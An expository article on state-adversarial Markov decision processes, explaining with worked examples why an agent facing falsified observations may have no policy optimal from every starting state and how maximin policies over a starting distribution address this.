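# Defining an optimal policy when an adversary falsifies a reinforcement-learning agent's observations

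## The state-adversarial decision problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Most of its theory assumes that the agent can see what situation it is in. A state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) drops this assumption. An adversary replaces what the agent observes with something false, within set limits, but leaves the real situation unchanged. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced the model in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* and illustrated it with a car that steers by GPS. If the receiver reports a position slightly to one side of the true one, the car plans its route from the wrong place and may drive into a wall. The adversary can represent an attacker who tampers with the receiver, or the worst error the receiver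 could make without tampering.

### The decision process without false readings

With a perfect receiver, the car faces an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). The state s is a full description of the situation, here the car's position. In each state the agent picks an action a, such as driving one block north. It earns a reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the route by which the car reached a corner does not affect what can happen there.

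A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so the return of a trip is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give a navigation example in which the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching its goal and nothing before. A route of d steps then has a return of γᵈ. With γ = 0.9, five steps return about 0.59 and ten steps about 0.35, so the best behaviour is to take the shortest path.

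A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Its value from a state is the average return the agent earns when it starts there. An optimal policy, in the classic sense, has a value at least as high as that of every other policy from every state. This is a strong requirement, because the same policy must be best for a car starting in the north of the city and for one starting in the south. Agarwal and colleagues prove that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that chooses actions without randomising and uses only the current state. Policies that also use earlier states and actions cannot achieve a higher value.

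The argument is short enough to give, and later sections depend on where it breaks. Let v*(s) be the highest value that any policy can reach from s. By the Markov property, what the car can still earn after arriving at s′ depends on s′ alone, so v* satisfies

v*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v*(s′) ].

Suppose the agent picks an action that attains the maximum in each state. If it follows these choices for k steps from s and then receives v* of the state the car has reached, the total value is exactly v*(s) for every k. Discounting shrinks that final reward towards zero as k grows, so the choices alone must earn v* from every state. The choices never conflict, because an agent that sees the true state can choose its action at one corner independently of its action at the next.

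### One step with a false reading

An SA-MDP adds to the MDP a perturbation set B(s), the set of states the adversary may report when the true state is s. The adversary uses its policy ν to choose which of these states to report.

1. The true state is s. The car stands at Fourth Street, and the adversary sees this.
2. The adversary picks a report ŝ from B(s), say Fifth Street. The agent sees only ŝ.
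3. The agent picks an action a with probability π(a | ŝ). At Fifth Street its policy would turn left, so it turns left.
4. The reward is R(s, a), the reward for turning left at Fourth Street.
5. The environment moves to a next true state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the adversary picks a new report from B(s′).

The report enters at one place only, the choice of action. Everything after that follows the true state.

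B(s) normally contains states close to s, so a report is inaccurate but still informative. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues experiment with simulated walking robots and let the adversary shift each coordinate of the robot's reading by at most a fixed amount ε. If B(s) contains only s, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP. The problem can also become trivial if the adversary may report any state at any time, according to the 2020 paper.

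An agent that could observe its reward at every step might infer the true state from it, and the falsified reports would then mislead it much less. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher et al., 2026) therefore solves the problem as a game in which the agent never observes its reward during play and relies on the reports and its own actions.

### What a policy may depend on

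An agent in an SA-MDP never sees the state s directly, so its policy can use only the information the agent has received. Researchers classify policies by how much of this information each one uses.

| Class | What the action at step t may depend on |
|---|---|
| Memoryless | the current report ŝₜ |
| Time-dependent | the current report ŝₜ and the step number t |
| History-dependent | all reports ŝ₀, …, ŝₜ and the agent's own earlier actions |

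Each class contains the one above it. Within each class, a policy is deterministic if it always selects a single action, and randomised if it may spread probability over several. Zhang and colleagues use "stationary" and "Markovian" for memoryless policies, whereas some authors call a policy Markov even when its rule changes with the step number.

In an ordinary MDP, memory does not increase the value an agent can earn from a given starting distribution b (the probabilities with which the first true state is drawn). For any history-dependent policy and any b, RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem* constructs a memoryless policy that takes each action in each state with the same discounted frequency, and so earns the same value. A different b can require a different memoryless policy. Memory can help when the agent's observations are falsified. If a car's reported position jumps three blocks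 in a second, there is good reason to doubt the reading, but only a history-dependent policy can take the jump into account.

Papers also differ in which policies they allow the adversary. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the adversary's policy ν is deterministic and memoryless. This fits many published attacks, in which the attacker computes a perturbation from the current input and a network with fixed parameters, so the same state always produces the same false observation. Kaplowitz and colleagues let both the agent and the adversary remember everything they have seen and done.

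### The worst-case value of a fixed policy

Fix a memoryless policy π and an adversary ν. Together they amount to a single policy acting on the true state, and ordinary MDP theory gives its value, V(s; π, ν). The worst-case value W(s; π) is the lowest value that any adversary can force from s. In their 2020 paper Zhang and colleagues showed that it satisfies

W(s; π) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) W(s′; π) ].

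This is a Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. For example, suppose a car must turn at junction J to reach its goal, and it reaches J from K, one block earlier. Turning at J earns a reward of 1 and ends the trip. Going straight at J, or turning at K, crashes the car into a wall and ends the trip with a reward of 0. The receiver can confuse the two places, so B(J) = B(K) = {J, K}. Suppose also that the policy turns with probability 0.9 when the observation is J and 0.2 when it is K, and that γ = 0.9.

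With true readings, the policy has a value of 0.9 from J and 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65, from K. When the adversary chooses the readings, reporting K at J cuts the chance of the right turn to 0.2, so W(J; π) = 0.2. At K, a true report gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.144, while reporting J gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. The worst adversary therefore reports J as K and K as J, and the value from K falls from about 0.65 to 0.018.

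The trip in that example ends, so one can work backwards from J. A process that loops has no last state to begin from, so one instead starts with any guess for W, puts it into the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. Repeating this converges because the right-hand side is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, then for a given report their right-hand sides differ by at most γd, because the rewards and probabilities are the same and the only difference is γ times an average of the differences between the guesses. Taking the minimum over reports cannot widen this gap, since the minima of two functions differ by no more than the largest difference between the functions. Each round therefore multiplies the error by at most γ, and only one solution can exist. Reducing the error below one per cent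 of its starting size takes at most 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and at most 459 at γ = 0.99.

The definition of W takes a separate minimum for every starting state, but when π is fixed and memoryless, a single ν achieves all of these minimums. This is because the adversary's own task is then an ordinary MDP, in which the state is the true state, which the adversary sees, and the actions are the reports. In state s, a report ŝ leads to s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a), and the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. To keep reports inside B(s), Zhang and colleagues penalise forbidden reports heavily enough that an optimal adversary never makes one. By the theorem about ordinary MDPs, some deterministic, memoryless ν is worst for the agent from every state, and the adversary could do no more damage by randomising or remembering. The 2020 assumption of a simple adversary therefore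 doesn't underestimate the worst case as long as the agent is memoryless too. Against an agent that remembers, the adversary may have to keep track of what the agent has seen.

If the starting state is drawn from a distribution b, the worst-case value of a memoryless policy π is the average of W(s; π) weighted by b, because a single adversary attains the minimum at every state. W(s; π) is also a lower bound on the policy's value under any observation errors that stay within B(s), whether or not they are deliberate.

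The adversary can do severe damage even when the agent's policy is optimal for the undisturbed problem. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues solved a small grid problem exactly, using a table instead of a neural network, and then let the adversary shift the reported position by one cell. The agent had walked straight to its target before, but now it repeatedly hit a trap. Because the solution was exact, the failure could not be blamed on a neural network's errors.

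### Two neighbouring models

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) also hides the state. The agent receives an observation o with probability O(o | s), and from its observations and actions it can compute a belief, a probability distribution over the true states. The environment fixes the observation probabilities, whatever policy the agent adopts. This model fits a GPS receiver whose errors scatter evenly around the true position, but not one that errs towards the nearest wall and would err in another direction if the car followed a different policy.

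Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that if the adversary's policy ν is fixed and memoryless, the agent's problem is a POMDP with O(ŝ | s) = ν(ŝ | s). But ν responds to the agent's policy π, so each change in π can bring a different worst adversary and with it a different POMDP. A belief computed for the old adversary may then be wrong under the new one. If the agent's policy is fixed instead, the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP, which is much easier to solve than a POMDP.

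In a robust MDP, an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set, but the agent always sees the true state. The model covers changes in dynamics, such as ice on the road or a load that makes the car heavier than its designers assumed. Papers on "robust reinforcement learning" often use this model, and their results do not carry over to false observations.

Robust MDPs, in which an adversary chooses the next-state probabilities, often keep the classic kind of optimum. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) identifies when a Bellman equation holds for them, making a memoryless policy optimal. The equation holds whenever the adversary can choose separately for each pair of state and action, which is called SA-rectangularity. It also holds when the adversary chooses separately for each state but its choices are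 linked across actions, provided that its permitted sets are convex (any mixture of two permitted choices is also permitted) and the agent may randomise. It can fail when an agent with memory faces an adversary that must make a single, permanent choice from a non-convex set, because the agent can then learn over time which dynamics it faces.

Where the equation does hold, the agent solves a small game at each state, choosing its action probabilities for that state alone. An SA-MDP can't be split into separate games by state, because the agent chooses action probabilities for each report, and several true states can produce the same report.

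### The classic definition under false observations

Carrying the classic definition over takes one change: the worst-case value replaces the ordinary value. A policy π* is state-robust optimal if

W(s; π*) ≥ W(s; π) for every state s and every policy π.

The comparison evaluates each policy against the adversary that is worst for it, so π* and π will often face different adversaries. "Every policy" means every policy in some stated class, and for history-dependent policies W is the minimum over adversaries that may also use the history. Most importantly, the same π* must be best from every state, which is a stronger requirement than each state having some best policy.

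When B(s) = {s} for every state s, the condition is the ordinary one, which some policy always meets. With larger perturbation sets, there may be no policy that meets it. Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2020 for memoryless policies, and Kaplowitz and colleagues showed it for history-dependent ones.

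## Why no policy is best from every starting state

Even a process with three states and two actions can lack a policy that is optimal under the classic definition. Zhang and colleagues built such a process for their 2020 proof about memoryless policies, and Kaplowitz and colleagues reused it in 2026 for policies with memory.

### The three-state process

The states S₁, S₂ and S₃ lie on a circle. The agent can either "stay" in its current state or "move" to the next one, with S₃ leading back to S₁. It earns a reward only by moving from S₁ or by staying in S₂ or S₃.

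| True state | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | reward 0, remains in S₁ | reward 1, goes to S₂ |
| S₂ | reward 1, remains in S₂ | reward 0, goes to S₃ |
| S₃ | reward 1, remains in S₃ | reward 0, goes to S₁ |

(The appendix to the 2020 paper prints different destinations for some of the actions in S₂ and S₃, but they do not fit the rewards and values given in the same appendix. The transitions in the table do.)

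The perturbation sets B(S₁), B(S₂) and B(S₃) each contain all three states, so the adversary may report any state at any time. The discount factor γ is 0.99. Earning a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and no policy can earn more than 100 from any state.

An agent that sees the true state can achieve a value of 100 from every state by moving in S₁ and staying in S₂ and S₃. Against the adversary, the same policy has a worst-case value of 0 from all three states. When the true state is S₁, the adversary can keep reporting S₂, so the agent stays in S₁ forever and receives no reward. When the true state is S₂, the adversary reports S₁, so the agent moves to S₃ without a reward. The adversary then reports S₁ again, and the agent moves to S₁, again without a reward, and remains there.

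The adversary can do this only because the policy depends on the reports. If the agent ignored them, false reports would have no effect, but the agent would also have to act the same way in S₁, where it should move, as in S₂ and S₃, where it should stay.

### Why randomising can help

A deterministic memoryless policy assigns one of the two actions to each of the three reports, so there are eight such policies. Six of them stay on at least one report and move on at least one. All six earn nothing, because the adversary can send a report that makes the agent stay when it is in S₁ and a report that makes it move when it is in S₂ or S₃.

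The remaining two policies don't depend on the reports. Always staying earns 0 from S₁ and 100 from S₂ or S₃. Always moving takes the agent around the circle and earns a reward on every third step. Its value is 33.67 from S₁, where the first reward comes immediately, 33.33 from S₃, where it comes one step later, and 33.00 from S₂, two steps later.

Now suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between staying and moving, whatever the report. In each state exactly one of the two actions earns 1, so the expected reward is 0.5 at every step and the worst-case value is 50 from every state. Of the two deterministic policies, always staying has a worst-case value below 50 from S₁, and always moving has one below 50 from all three states.

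This proves Theorem 3 of Zhang and colleagues: in some SA-MDPs, there is a randomised policy that does better than each deterministic memoryless policy from at least one state. In an ordinary MDP, every randomised policy has a deterministic one that does at least as well from every state. A deterministic policy can still beat the coin from a particular state, as always staying does from S₂, where it earns twice as much.

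Randomising helps because a memoryless agent whose observations carry no information cannot tell when it is stuck. If it always stays, it may remain in S₁ forever, but an occasional random move gets it out. Randomising can also help when there is no adversary. The forum post *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* describes two states, 1a and 1b, that an agent can't tell apart. Action A in 1a gives the agent a reward of −R and leaves it there, and so does action B in 1b. A memoryless agent that always plays A receives −R at every step once it is in 1a, and the same happens in 1b to one that always plays B. An agent that randomises between the two actions doesn't get stuck in either state.

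### The trade-off between starting states

The fair coin is easy to improve on. Let the agent stay with probability p at every step and ignore the reports. The adversary then has no influence, and the Bellman equation for the worst-case value becomes three linear equations:

W(S₁) = (1 − p)(1 + γW(S₂)) + pγW(S₁)

W(S₂) = p(1 + γW(S₂)) + (1 − p)γW(S₃)

W(S₃) = p(1 + γW(S₃)) + (1 − p)γW(S₁)

Solving them at γ = 0.99 gives the following values.

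| Probability of staying, p | From S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Staying with probability p = 0.9 gives a higher value than flipping a coin from every starting state. The agent spends about ten steps in each state before it moves on, and in two of the three states it collects a reward on most steps. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about 19 to the value from S₂ and about 8 to the value from S₃, but it lowers the value from S₁ by about 18, because an agent that starts there then waits a hundred steps on average before it leaves.

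Suppose a memoryless policy stays with different probabilities on different reports. The adversary can report S₁ at every step, which makes the agent act like a policy that ignores the reports and always stays with the probability assigned to S₁. From any state, the original policy's worst-case value can't be higher than that simpler policy's value. Among policies that ignore the reports, only p = 1 reaches 100 from S₂, and it earns nothing from S₁. So no memoryless policy is best from all three states, which is Theorem 4 of Zhang and colleagues.

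Their own proof starts from the policy that always stays, which has a value of 100 from S₂ and S₃. An optimal policy would have to match that value, so it would have to stay for certain on the reports S₂ and S₃, since the adversary might report truthfully. It would also have to stay for certain on the report S₁, since the adversary could send that report in S₂ or S₃. Only the policy that always stays meets these conditions, and the coin has a higher value from S₁.

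Later authors have sometimes read more into the two theorems than they prove. For example, *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026), a paper on the safety of language models, summarises the 2020 results as showing that optimal policies "must be history-dependent or randomized". Theorem 3 only compares randomised policies with deterministic ones, and Theorem 4 shows that an optimal memoryless policy, randomised or not, does not always exist. Neither theorem implies that a policy with memory would be optimal, and Zhang and colleagues left that question open. They concluded that the classic definition was "probably not suitable" for SA-MDPs and suggested that researchers try a different definition or a richer class of policies, such as history-dependent ones.

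### Why memory does not remove the problem

One reason to expect memory to help is that an agent starting in S₁ can follow the rule "move once, then stay forever". It earns 1 for moving to S₂ and 1 for every later step there, for a total of 100. The reports don't affect this total, because the rule uses only the step number. The best memoryless policy guarantees only about 61 from S₁.

The same rule does worse from other starting states. From S₂, it loses the first reward and earns 99. From S₃, it takes the agent into S₁ and keeps it there, so it earns nothing. The agent would need to work out where it started, which the adversary can prevent.

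Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that no use of past reports and actions gets around this. Suppose that some history-dependent policy π is state-robust optimal. It must guarantee 100 from S₃, because always staying does. It must also guarantee at least 50 from S₁, because the coin does. These two requirements contradict each other:

1. Start in S₁ against an adversary that always tells the truth. If π always stayed, the agent would earn nothing, so there must be a first step n at which it moves with some probability q above zero. By then the agent has received n + 1 reports of S₁ and has stayed n times.
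2. Start in S₃ instead, and let the adversary report S₁ at every step up to and including step n. The agent receives the same reports as before, so it again stays n times. The true state remains S₃ throughout.
3. At step n the agent has the same history as in the first case, so it moves with probability q. In S₃ this earns 0 where staying would have earned 1. The agent can't make up the loss later, because no step pays more than 1. Its expected return is therefore at most 100 − qγⁿ, which is below the 100 that π was supposed to guarantee.

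Kaplowitz and colleagues prove in Theorem 2.2 that no such policy π exists. Their argument holds for any γ between 0 and 1, since always staying guarantees 1/(1 − γ) from S₃ and the coin guarantees half as much from S₁.

The proof also covers time-dependent policies, since they are a special case of history-dependent ones. It covers randomised policies too, because step 3 holds for any q above zero.

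A policy with the best possible guarantee from S₃ can't guarantee anything above 0 from S₁. By the same argument as before, a policy that guarantees the full 100 from S₃ can never move after an unbroken run of S₁ reports. If the agent starts in S₁ and the adversary reports that state truthfully, the agent never moves and earns exactly 0.

### How much memory can still achieve

A less demanding designer can do better with memory than without it. For example, an agent can move at the first step with probability 2/3 and, if it moved, move again at the second step with probability 1/2. Otherwise, and at all later steps, it stays. It then makes zero, one or two moves in total, with probability 1/3 for each number. From any starting state, two of these three outcomes leave it in a state where staying is rewarded. This policy guarantees about 66.3 from every start, compared with 60.7 from the worst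 start for the memoryless policy with p = 0.9.

There is little room for further improvement. Suppose the adversary reports S₁ at every step to three copies of the agent, one starting in each state. All three receive the same reports, so they follow the same rule, and they can use the same random draws. At each step, then, either all three stay or all three move, and they always occupy three different states. Two of them earn a reward if they stay, but only one does if they move. Together they earn at most 2 per step, so their returns add up to at most 200.

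Therefore, W(S₁; π) + W(S₂; π) + W(S₃; π) ≤ 200 for every policy π, with or without memory. For each starting state, some policy guarantees 100, so a state-robust optimal policy would need a sum of 300. No policy can guarantee more than 66.7 from all three states.

Both this bound and the proof of Theorem 2.2 assume that the agent does not see its rewards during play. If it did, it could stay once and check its reward. A reward of 1 would mean it was in S₂ or S₃ and should keep staying, while a reward of 0 would mean it was in S₁ and should move once, then stay. This policy guarantees 99 from S₁ and 100 from the other two states.

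Even if the agent could see its rewards, no policy would be best from every starting state. The agent must move on the first step to earn 100 from S₁, but stay on that step to earn 100 from S₃. The adversary can report S₁ first in both cases, and the agent has not yet received a reward that could help it distinguish them. Seeing rewards would make the unavoidable loss much smaller, but still no policy would meet the classic definition of optimal.

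### What the proof depends on

A much weaker adversary than the one in the example can still prevent any policy from being best from every starting state. The example's adversary may report any state, which makes the reports worthless, and a real sensor error would rarely be so large. However, the proof of Theorem 2.2 uses only two of the permitted reports: S₁ reported truthfully in S₁ and falsely in S₃. Suppose B(S₁) contains only S₁, B(S₂) contains only S₂, and B(S₃) contains S₁ and S₃. The adversary can then lie only in S₃, by reporting S₁, but the same proof still works. If S₁ is also removed from B(S₃), every report is true and the ordinary optimum applies again. The failure therefore requires perturbation sets that overlap, and a small overlap can be enough.

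Overlap does not prevent a state-robust optimal policy if the same action is best in all the states that the adversary can confuse. Suppose staying in S₁ also earned a reward of 1. Always staying would then guarantee 100 from every state, even if the adversary could report any state, so that policy would be state-robust optimal. Theorem 2.2 allows such cases because it establishes only that some SA-MDPs have no state-robust optimal policy. The original example has none because staying forever is the only way to earn 100 from S₃ but the worst thing to do in S₁.

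A robust MDP, where the adversary chooses transition probabilities instead of reports, can also lack a policy that is best from every starting state. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), when the set of permitted transition probabilities can take any form, including one that links the adversary's choices in different states, the optimal policy may need to use the history, and there may be no uniformly optimal policy even among history-dependent ones. Links between states also matter in the SA-MDP, where shared reports tie together the agent's choices rather than the adversary's.

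The remaining premise is that one policy must be best from every starting state. Without it, the contradiction disappears. An agent that knows it starts in S₁ can move once and then stay, and an agent that knows it starts in S₃ can simply stay. Both are certain to earn 100, the most any policy can earn. Theorem 2.2 rules out a single policy that does both, but it leaves open whether there is a best policy once the starting distribution b is fixed. A finite SA-MDP always has a best history-dependent policy for a fixed b, as Kaplowitz and colleagues also proved, and this policy is the agent's strategy in an equilibrium with the adversary.

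## Optimality for a given starting distribution

A designer often knows roughly where an agent will start. If a delivery car leaves from one depot on most days and from another on the rest, the designer can look for a policy that performs best on average over those starts, even if it is not the best possible from every street in the city.

Han, Su and their co-authors turned this idea into a definition. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, take the worst-case value from each state and average it over the starting distribution b:

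W(b; π) = Σₛ b(s) W(s; π).

A "robust agent policy" is one that maximises this average, which makes it the maximin policy for b. The classic definition compares two policies state by state, and each may have a higher value than the other in some states. The average gives every policy a single number, so the designer can always rank any two policies.

Because the adversary sees the true starting state, this average of worst cases is also the worst average, and a maximin policy solves

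max over π of min over ν of Σₛ b(s) V(s; π, ν).

### Why a maximin policy exists

The values of a set of policies can approach a limit that no policy in the set reaches. Han and colleagues prove that this can't happen for memoryless policies when there are finitely many states and actions. An outline of their proof follows.

1. A memoryless policy is a finite list of probabilities, one for each pair of report and action. The set of all such lists is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
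2. For a given adversary, the expected reward at step t is a sum of products of these probabilities. It changes continuously as they change.
3. The rewards from step n onwards add at most γⁿRₘₐₓ/(1 − γ) to the return, where Rₘₐₓ is the largest absolute reward. This limit is the same for all policies and adversaries, so the full return is continuous too.
4. The minimum over adversaries is still continuous. The simplest reason is that some deterministic, memoryless adversary is always worst for a memoryless agent, and there are only finitely many of those.
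5. A continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum.

The proof doesn't provide a way to find the maximum, and it doesn't show that the policy forms a saddle point with some memoryless adversary. Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that it does when both the agent and the adversary have memory. The objective isn't concave in general, so a search that improves the policy in small steps can stop at a policy that is only locally optimal.

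### How the best policy changes with b

In the three-state process, always staying earns nothing from S₁ and 100 from the other two states, so its average is 100(1 − b(S₁)). The fair coin averages 50 for every b. Always staying therefore ranks higher than the coin when b(S₁) is below 1/2 and lower when it is above 1/2.

Neither is the best choice where they tie. The table uses an equal split of the remaining probability between S₂ and S₃, and also lists the best policies of each kind.

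| b(S₁) | Always stay | Fair coin | Best memoryless policy | Best policy with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 (always stay) | 100 (always stay) |
| 1/3 | 66.7 | 50 | 66.7 (always stay) | 66.7 (always stay) |
| 1/2 | 50 | 50 | 63.6 (stay with probability 0.95) | 74.8 (move once, then stay) |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 60.7 (stay with probability 0.9) | 100 (move once, then stay) |

The coin is not a maximin policy for any b, because staying with probability 0.9 does better from all three states. Always staying is best until b(S₁) reaches 101/301, or about 0.336. Beyond that, an agent with memory does better by moving once and then staying, which earns 100 from S₁ and 99 from S₂. A memoryless agent should start to move occasionally at the same threshold.

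Memory adds nothing at b(S₁) = 1/3 but adds about 39 when the agent is certain to start in S₁. The choice of b affects both which policy is best and how much a designer would gain from a more complicated one.

### A test for the classic optimum

The averaged objective also gives a test for whether a state-robust optimal policy exists. Han and colleagues don't state this test, but it follows from the definitions in a few lines.

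Let W*(b) be the highest value of W(b; π) over all policies in a given class, and write W*(s) when the starting state is certain to be s. For a fixed policy, W(b; π) is affine in b, so W*, the maximum of these functions, is convex. Its value at a mixture of two distributions is at most the same mixture of its values at each, because a single policy must be used for both.

**A state-robust optimal policy exists exactly when W* is affine.**

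Suppose first that such a policy exists. It has the highest value from every state, so it has the highest average value for every b. W* is therefore that policy's average value, which is affine in b.

Now suppose that W* is affine. Choose a b that gives every state a positive probability, and let π* be a maximin policy for it. Affinity means that W*(b) = Σₛ b(s) W*(s), and the choice of π* means that W*(b) = Σₛ b(s) W(s; π*). Subtracting gives

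Σₛ b(s) [W*(s) − W(s; π*)] = 0.

None of the brackets can be negative, since W*(s) is the best value from s. All the weights are positive, so every bracket must be zero. The policy π* is therefore best from every state.

The second half uses affinity at only one distribution, so we can test a process with three states by solving four problems, one for each certain start and one for, say, equal odds. The gap between the average over certain starts and the value at equal odds is the average reward lost by having to choose a policy without knowing the start. In the example, policies with memory can earn 100 from each certain start but only 66.7 at equal odds, a gap of 33.3. For memoryless policies, the average over certain starts is 86.9 and the gap is 20.2.

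The nearest published result is in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, which proves that the permitted set of transitions is rectangular if and only if, for every choice of rewards, some policy is optimal from every start. That is a condition on the set, whereas the affine test applies to one process with its own rewards. The optimal policy also depends on the start in a five-state example from *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), where two starting states each have an optimal memoryless policy but no memoryless policy is optimal from both.

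If b gives every state a positive probability, a maximin policy is undominated, meaning that no other policy does at least as well from every state and better from at least one. Such a policy would also have a higher average under b. A maximin policy can be dominated if b gives some states zero probability. Suppose a car always starts in the south of a city, never reaches the north and never receives a report of a northern street. Its policy could steer into a wall at every northern corner and still be a maximin policy for b.

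### Letting the adversary choose the start

A designer who has no idea where the agent will begin can give that choice to the adversary as well. The agent then maximises its lowest value over all starting states,

max over π of min over s of W(s; π).

A best memoryless policy exists under this definition as well. The minimum of finitely many continuous functions is continuous, so the last step of the earlier proof still applies. If a state-robust optimal policy exists, it is also optimal in this sense.

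In the three-state process, the best guarantees are the values already found, 60.7 for policies without memory and 66.3 for policies with memory. When the agent has memory, 66.3 is also the minimum of W*(b) over all starting distributions b. The adversary's most harmful choice is to draw the starting state almost evenly from the three states.

The reward lost by using the policy with memory depends on the agent's actual starting distribution. If the possible starting states are equally likely, the policy earns only about 0.3 less than always staying. If the agent always starts in S₂, it earns about 34 less than the 100 that always staying would earn.

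States from which the agent can earn nothing cause a worse problem. Adding one such state to the process makes the lowest value of every policy 0, so every policy is optimal under this definition, including one that also earns nothing from S₁, S₂ and S₃. Averaging over a given b avoids this problem because such a state adds zero to every policy's total. A compromise is to let the adversary choose b from a limited set of plausible distributions that exclude these states as starting points.

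### Where b comes from, and what an error costs

Han and colleagues include the starting distribution b in the description of the problem and treat the probability it gives each state as a measure of that state's importance. Specifying b is easy in a simulator, because the programmer decides how episodes begin, but in a deployed system someone has to estimate it.

The choice of b can determine whether the adversary has any influence. When Kaplowitz and colleagues tested their solver on the video game Freeway, they found that an agent could play optimally from the game's usual start by following a fixed sequence of actions, without using its observations, so the adversary had no effect. They therefore let the game run for random lengths of time and searched for two screens similar enough for the adversary to make the agent confuse them. The two screens they found were 486.7 apart, within the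 permitted distance of 500, and they set b to start the game at each with probability one half. Their result therefore measures the effect of false observations under a b that they built to make those observations matter.

The same thing happens in any deterministic process when the agent knows its starting state and can remember its own actions, because it can then work out the true state at every step. A policy that looks perfectly robust under a single certain start may therefore do so because the start is known, rather than because the policy handles false observations well.

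Suppose a designer believes that b(S₁) = 0.3, with 0.35 for each of the other states, and so chooses the policy of always staying, which has an expected worst-case value of 70. If b(S₁) is really 0.5, the agent earns 50, whereas a policy with memory could have earned about 75. If the agent always starts in S₁, it earns nothing.

This loss has a general limit when every reward lies between 0 and 1. Let δ be half the sum of the absolute differences between the assumed and true probabilities. Switching from the assumed b to the true one changes the value of any policy by at most δ/(1 − γ). The policy that is optimal for the assumed b can lose up to that much value, and the policy that is optimal for the true b can gain up to the same amount, so the total loss is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). In the example, δ is 0.2 and the limit is 40, while the actual loss is about 25. When γ is near 1, the limit can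 be large even if the error in b is small.

### Why the policy may stop being optimal later

In an ordinary MDP, a policy that is optimal from the start remains optimal from every state it can reach. The maximin definition doesn't guarantee this. For example, suppose a memoryless agent always starts in S₁ and stays with probability 0.9. Its first move takes it to S₂, where always staying would earn 100. The agent earns only 65.9 from there because it can't tell that it has arrived and keeps moving occasionally.

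An agent with memory might try to solve the problem again after each report, using a new starting distribution for the remaining steps. To do so, it needs to know how likely each true state now is, which depends on how the adversary chooses its reports. If the agent trusts the latest report, the adversary can report S₂ when the true state is S₁, and the agent will stay in S₁ and gain nothing.

Even a maximin policy with full memory guarantees a value only at the start. The agent may choose a poor continuation after reports that the equilibrium adversary would never send. This doesn't violate the definition as long as the adversary can't lower the agent's total value by sending those reports. An engineer who wants good decisions after every possible history needs a stronger criterion than optimality at b.

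### Several agents with separate false reports

Han and colleagues developed their definition for a team, and the single-agent SA-MDP is its simplest case. In their "state-adversarial Markov game", the agents share one reward but each has its own adversary, so two agents can receive different reports of the same true state. The existence proof still works because the team's memoryless policies can together be written as a finite list of probabilities.

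Again, there may be no policy that is best from every state. The paper's example has two agents, two actions and two states, here called M for "match" and D for "differ".

| True state | Agents choose the same action | Agents choose different actions |
|---|---|---|
| M | reward 1, goes to D | reward 0, remains in M |
| D | reward 0, goes to M | reward 1, remains in D |

Each adversary may report either state, and γ is 0.99. If the agents always choose different actions, they earn 0 from M and 100 from D. If each chooses by tossing a fair coin, they earn 50 from either state. Any policy that guarantees 100 from D must choose different actions for every pair of reports, since the adversaries could send any pair there. The agents then never match in M either, so they earn 0 from M instead of the 50 they could get by tossing coins, and no policy is best from both states.

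Separate reports also create a weakness that a single agent doesn't have. Suppose both agents pick the first action when they see M and the second when they see D. They choose the same action whenever their reports agree. According to the paper's appendix, the adversaries have no power over agents that match in both states, and such policies are worth about 50. This is true only if neither agent uses its report. Otherwise the adversaries can send M to one agent and D to the other, and the agents then choose different actions in state M and earn nothing. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

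The paper's second negative result is that an equilibrium valid from every state does not always exist. In ordinary games with changing states, one can find an equilibrium for each state separately and combine them into one that holds everywhere. Han and colleagues show that each state of their game has its own equilibrium, but these may require the agent to respond differently to the same report, so they cannot always be combined.

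The conclusion is right, but the paper's counterexample doesn't establish it. The paper changes the game so that matching in M keeps the agents in M, and choosing different actions there sends them to D. It argues that in an equilibrium the agents would have to match with certainty in M and differ with certainty in D. But its definition only requires that no single agent or adversary can gain by changing its policy alone. Two agents that choose their actions by tossing fair coins meet this condition from both states. If one agent tosses a coin, the chance of a match is one half whatever the other does, and the adversaries can't influence agents that ignore the reported observations. The coin-tossing policies are therefore an equilibrium, although they earn 50 where a coordinated team could earn 100 from a known start.

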